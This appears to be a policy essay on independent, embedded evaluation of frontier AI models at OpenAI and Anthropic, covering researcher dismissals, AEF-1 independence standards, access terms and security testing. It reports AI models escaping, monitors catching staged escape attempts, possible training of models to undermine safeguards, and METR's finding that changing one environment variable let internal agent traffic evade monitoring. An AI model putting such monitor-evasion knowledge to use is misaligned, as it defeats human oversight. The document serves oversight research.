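On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

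The researchers dispute this account. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

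OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said that its work required "a high degree of trust". It didn't specify what the researchers had shared, so outsiders can't tell whether they broke a reasonable rule. The researchers said they feared that the dismissals and OpenAI's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. That effect is plausible whichever account is right, because employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may avoid talking to evaluators at all.

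Before evaluators arrive, an isolated developer should tell staff in writing which subjects they can discuss freely, which documents they can show, and who can approve anything else the same day. The developer should promise not to punish anyone who follows these rules, even if the information they share is embarrassing. Staff also need a way to reach the oversight body without going through their managers, preferably on the isolated network, so they can send evidence without carrying a file out of the building.

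## Judging whether outside scrutiny is still independent

Suppose an evaluator spends six weeks at an air-gapped site and reports that the developer's monitors caught 47 of 50 staged escape attempts. The developer approved the evaluator's staff, lent them laptops, supplied the logs and decided which monitors they could attack. Nobody outside can repeat the work, so readers have to judge the figure largely by the terms the evaluator worked under.

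Evaluators of connected models depend on developers too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies picked. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Any researcher can run a harder test on a public chatbot if the company picks a flattering one, but the developer's chosen evaluators may be the only outsiders who test an isolated model.

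The developer can also choose when to invite outside assessors. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may agree to one-off reviews mainly when they expect good results. An exit clause would make this worse by letting developers withdraw after seeing bad results. If three of ten assessments found serious problems and the developers withdrew from those three, the public would see seven clean reports. Announcing every assessment before it begins makes a missing report obvious. OpenAI announced its November pilots in advance, which counts in its favour.

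### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The main attempt to standardise these terms is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so one of OpenAI's four assessors helped write the standard that readers might use to judge its work.

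Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist covers points such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR completed the checklist for its report on AI agents inside four companies, and Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI.

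The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds conditions for work inside a company. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They should be able to speak directly to the developer's board and have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments. They should also have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

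These conditions suggest five questions that readers can ask about any evaluation. Transluce has published its terms in enough detail to try them out:

| Question | What would answer it | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The evaluator's income from the developer, and its donors' stakes in AI companies | Transluce and its staff take no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
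| Who chose the questions? | The scope the evaluator first requested, beside the final one | Transluce reviews selected OpenAI tests and can run some of its own |
| What did the developer refuse? | A dated list of requests, decisions and reasons | Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions |
| Who could block publication? | The wording of the clause | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
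| Could a finding delay training or release? | The person who could order a delay, and the results that would trigger one | The published terms don't provide for this, though a board committee receives the full findings |

Transluce does well on payment and on disclosing refusals. Its weakest answers are on publication and delay, which matter more for an isolated model. A company can more easily ignore a private warning about a model the public has never heard of, because customers and regulators are less likely to hear about it than about a warning on a popular product.

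OpenAI has shown that it can stop training. It did so twice in 2026, but in response to its own models escaping rather than to an outside finding. Anthropic did act on an outside finding during METR's March visit, taking less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some helper agents unmonitored, according to Charnock and colleagues. But fixing a bug is far less disruptive than delaying a large training run, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declines to act. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

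#### Gaps in the standard

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the 19 pages of AEF-1 omit conflict-of-interest safeguards common in medical and scientific publishing. The employment question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month, finished a consulting job or has an offer waiting. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

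This gap has already affected real checklists. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". That was literally correct, and METR doesn't seem to have hidden the discussions, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the case. But a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the conflict.

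The rule on control also covers only the developer under evaluation. AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a rival from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in before OpenAI chose it as an assessor. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The checklist could ask about the past four years and about any current job discussions. Excluding everyone with past ties would be harder because, as Charnock and colleagues note, few people have the necessary expertise. An isolated site would have even fewer candidates, since they would also need to pass its vetting. Disclosing old ties is probably enough in most cases, but an evaluator who is negotiating a job with the developer should leave the team.

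Dependence on future access is harder to fix. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI haven't settled the details of the fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce may therefore be writing its report while it negotiates for deeper access, which gives it a reason to be gentle even though it takes no money. OpenAI could remove much of that pressure by signing the second agreement before it sees the first report.

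### Altman's pledge and the November terms

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. He did so after Anthropic had made its own pledge and details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. In its November announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

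Those resources are valuable, but the assessors lack freedoms that employees have. Employees can read internal messages, learn what other teams are worried about, and usually have a substantive conversation with a colleague without company approval.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and called the four groups credible, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and didn't mention the September pledge. To him, this looked like a retreat to a weaker promise, though he hoped the pilots would lead to the stronger one. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

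The critics quoted by NPR focused on what the assessors might never hear about. Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor fails whenever a certain server restarts, which an evaluator wouldn't know to ask about. This information matters especially when the developer has chosen the documents.

The question of Apollo Research's scope is more serious because it affects what the pilot can show. Apollo has said that the pilot's terms don't meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes, and Nightingale's researchers think the limited access could prevent a definitive result. Apollo's Alex Meinke complains that OpenAI reduced the assignment to part of one model's training. Even if it did, the pilot could still disprove OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage models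 to undermine their safeguards by finding one clear counterexample. But finding none in that part would provide little evidence about the rest of the training or about other models.

In September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. By accepting less in November, it gained evidence it couldn't have got from outside, but it also lent its name to a programme it considered inadequate. That decision is defensible because Apollo kept the right to explain the programme's limits in public, but it would be harder to defend if the final report played those limits down.

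#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says this is a first phase. Its spokesperson told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish good practice, because embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. The evaluators partly agree, with Apollo calling its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and Transluce calling its own a first step.

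A narrow scope is reasonable in a first phase, because OpenAI has to learn how to host these teams and a small project with disclosed limits is better than none. Being in a first phase is a weaker reason to restrict publication, because OpenAI needs no new infrastructure to let Transluce report a failure rate for an internal model. The claim about standards is only partly right. No standard is generally accepted, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions for embedded work two months earlier.

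Readers can check OpenAI's argument against the 2027 agreements. The November terms will look like a cautious start if the new agreements let assessors talk to staff without first involving the company, evaluate more models, and report results on internal ones. Changing only the length of the visits would leave the main complaints unanswered.

OpenAI could also improve the programme by having two groups investigate the same question. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI has chosen four groups, but their tasks are mostly separate, so one group's mistake might go unnoticed. If Apollo and METR independently examined the same training run and disagreed about whether it rewarded deception, readers would learn how much the answer depended on the evaluator.

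### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's promise is more specific than OpenAI's. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and would give an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic could remove details for security, legal or commercial reasons, or to keep another party's secrets, but it couldn't remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

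Nobody has yet published an account of such a permanent team at work. METR's three-week visit in March came before the pledge. METR has since published its October review and its November assessment. Both are substantial outside scrutiny, but neither shows that Anthropic has given evaluators the continuous access Amodei described. Anthropic has promised more than OpenAI and hosted an on-site evaluator first, but by early December only OpenAI had announced a programme with several named groups.

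The promised limits on redaction are also loose. They might allow the same cuts that Anthropic made to METR's November assessment, because the evidence it removed would probably count as commercially sensitive.

Evaluators with permanent access who work beside a safety team for a year may come to like its members and become less willing to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having off-site colleagues review the findings. At an air-gapped facility, those colleagues would also need vetting, and they should probably visit only occasionally to keep some distance.

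EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's researchers must wait 14 days before they can use a newly trained frontier model. An outside team could use those two weeks to run an automated screen and some manual tests. The wait would be an outside check only if Anthropic let the team's results extend it.

### Testing the security of evaluator access

Developers justify many restrictions on evaluators as protection against theft, but that danger needs evidence too. No developer has published a test of whether an attacker could use an embedded evaluator's access to steal a model or change an evaluation's results.

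METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring is the nearest example. METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, made the system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so monitors were much less likely to check it. The result shows that a developer can overlook a simple flaw in its own defences. It doesn't show that a visitor could get round the controls on people, because METR was testing controls on AI agents.

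The developer could run a fairly simple test of whether someone with an evaluator's access could steal the weights. It would hire a separate security team, give its members the same laptops, accounts and room as an evaluator, and ask them to remove a harmless file stored under the same protection as the weights. Guards and monitoring staff wouldn't know when the attempts would happen. The developer would then publish the number of attempts, how many succeeded and how quickly staff noticed. Even 20 failures in a row would leave some doubt, because an attacker who succeeds 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result.

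At present, the developer would usually be the first to know about real abuse, because it owns the logs. But it might miss the abuse, as Anthropic did for about two weeks when a private chat group was using Mythos Preview. Developers should therefore send each evaluation organisation a daily list of logins from that organisation's staff accounts. The organisation could quickly spot a session on a day when nobody was at the site, and the list would reveal almost nothing about the model.

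According to an EconoTimes headline, the Financial Times has reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers. That strengthens the case for isolating models to prevent theft, but it also means that keeping evaluators out wouldn't make either company secure, since a state would have other ways in.

### Whether isolation is an excuse for secrecy

A company behind an air gap can refuse almost any request by citing security, and outsiders will find this hard to dispute. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, an air-gapped developer could show independent experts very little and still advertise that they had visited.

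Charnock and colleagues argue that locked rooms and company laptops make sensitive material safer to show to evaluators working on site. By that reasoning, stronger security should lead to deeper access. METR's visit to Anthropic supports this, but the developer still has to grant the access. When METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI, they couldn't question the model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

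The best approach is therefore to ask, for each restriction, what theft it would prevent that the room and the laptop don't already prevent. A ban on phones passes this test because a phone can photograph a screen. The rule that OpenAI must be told before an unapproved employee talks in depth to Apollo does little to protect the weights, because nobody could pass them on in a conversation. The rule may protect trade secrets, but then OpenAI should justify it that way and explain why a confidentiality agreement isn't enough.

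Internal messages are harder to share because they mix safety discussions with personal information and unrelated business plans. The developer could let evaluators search only the channels that the teams under assessment use, on a company laptop, without copying anything. If it refuses even that, it should give a specific reason that the evaluators can publish.

A developer that moves a model behind an air gap should publish a list of what evaluators could see before and after the move. Evaluators would unavoidably lose some access, such as remote logins and tests on the live internet. In return, the developer should be able to offer them more access on site to source code, monitoring records and the model's internals, because the new controls make these harder to steal. If evaluators lose remote access and gain nothing on site, the developer will have used isolation to reduce scrutiny,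 whatever its reasons for building the air gap.
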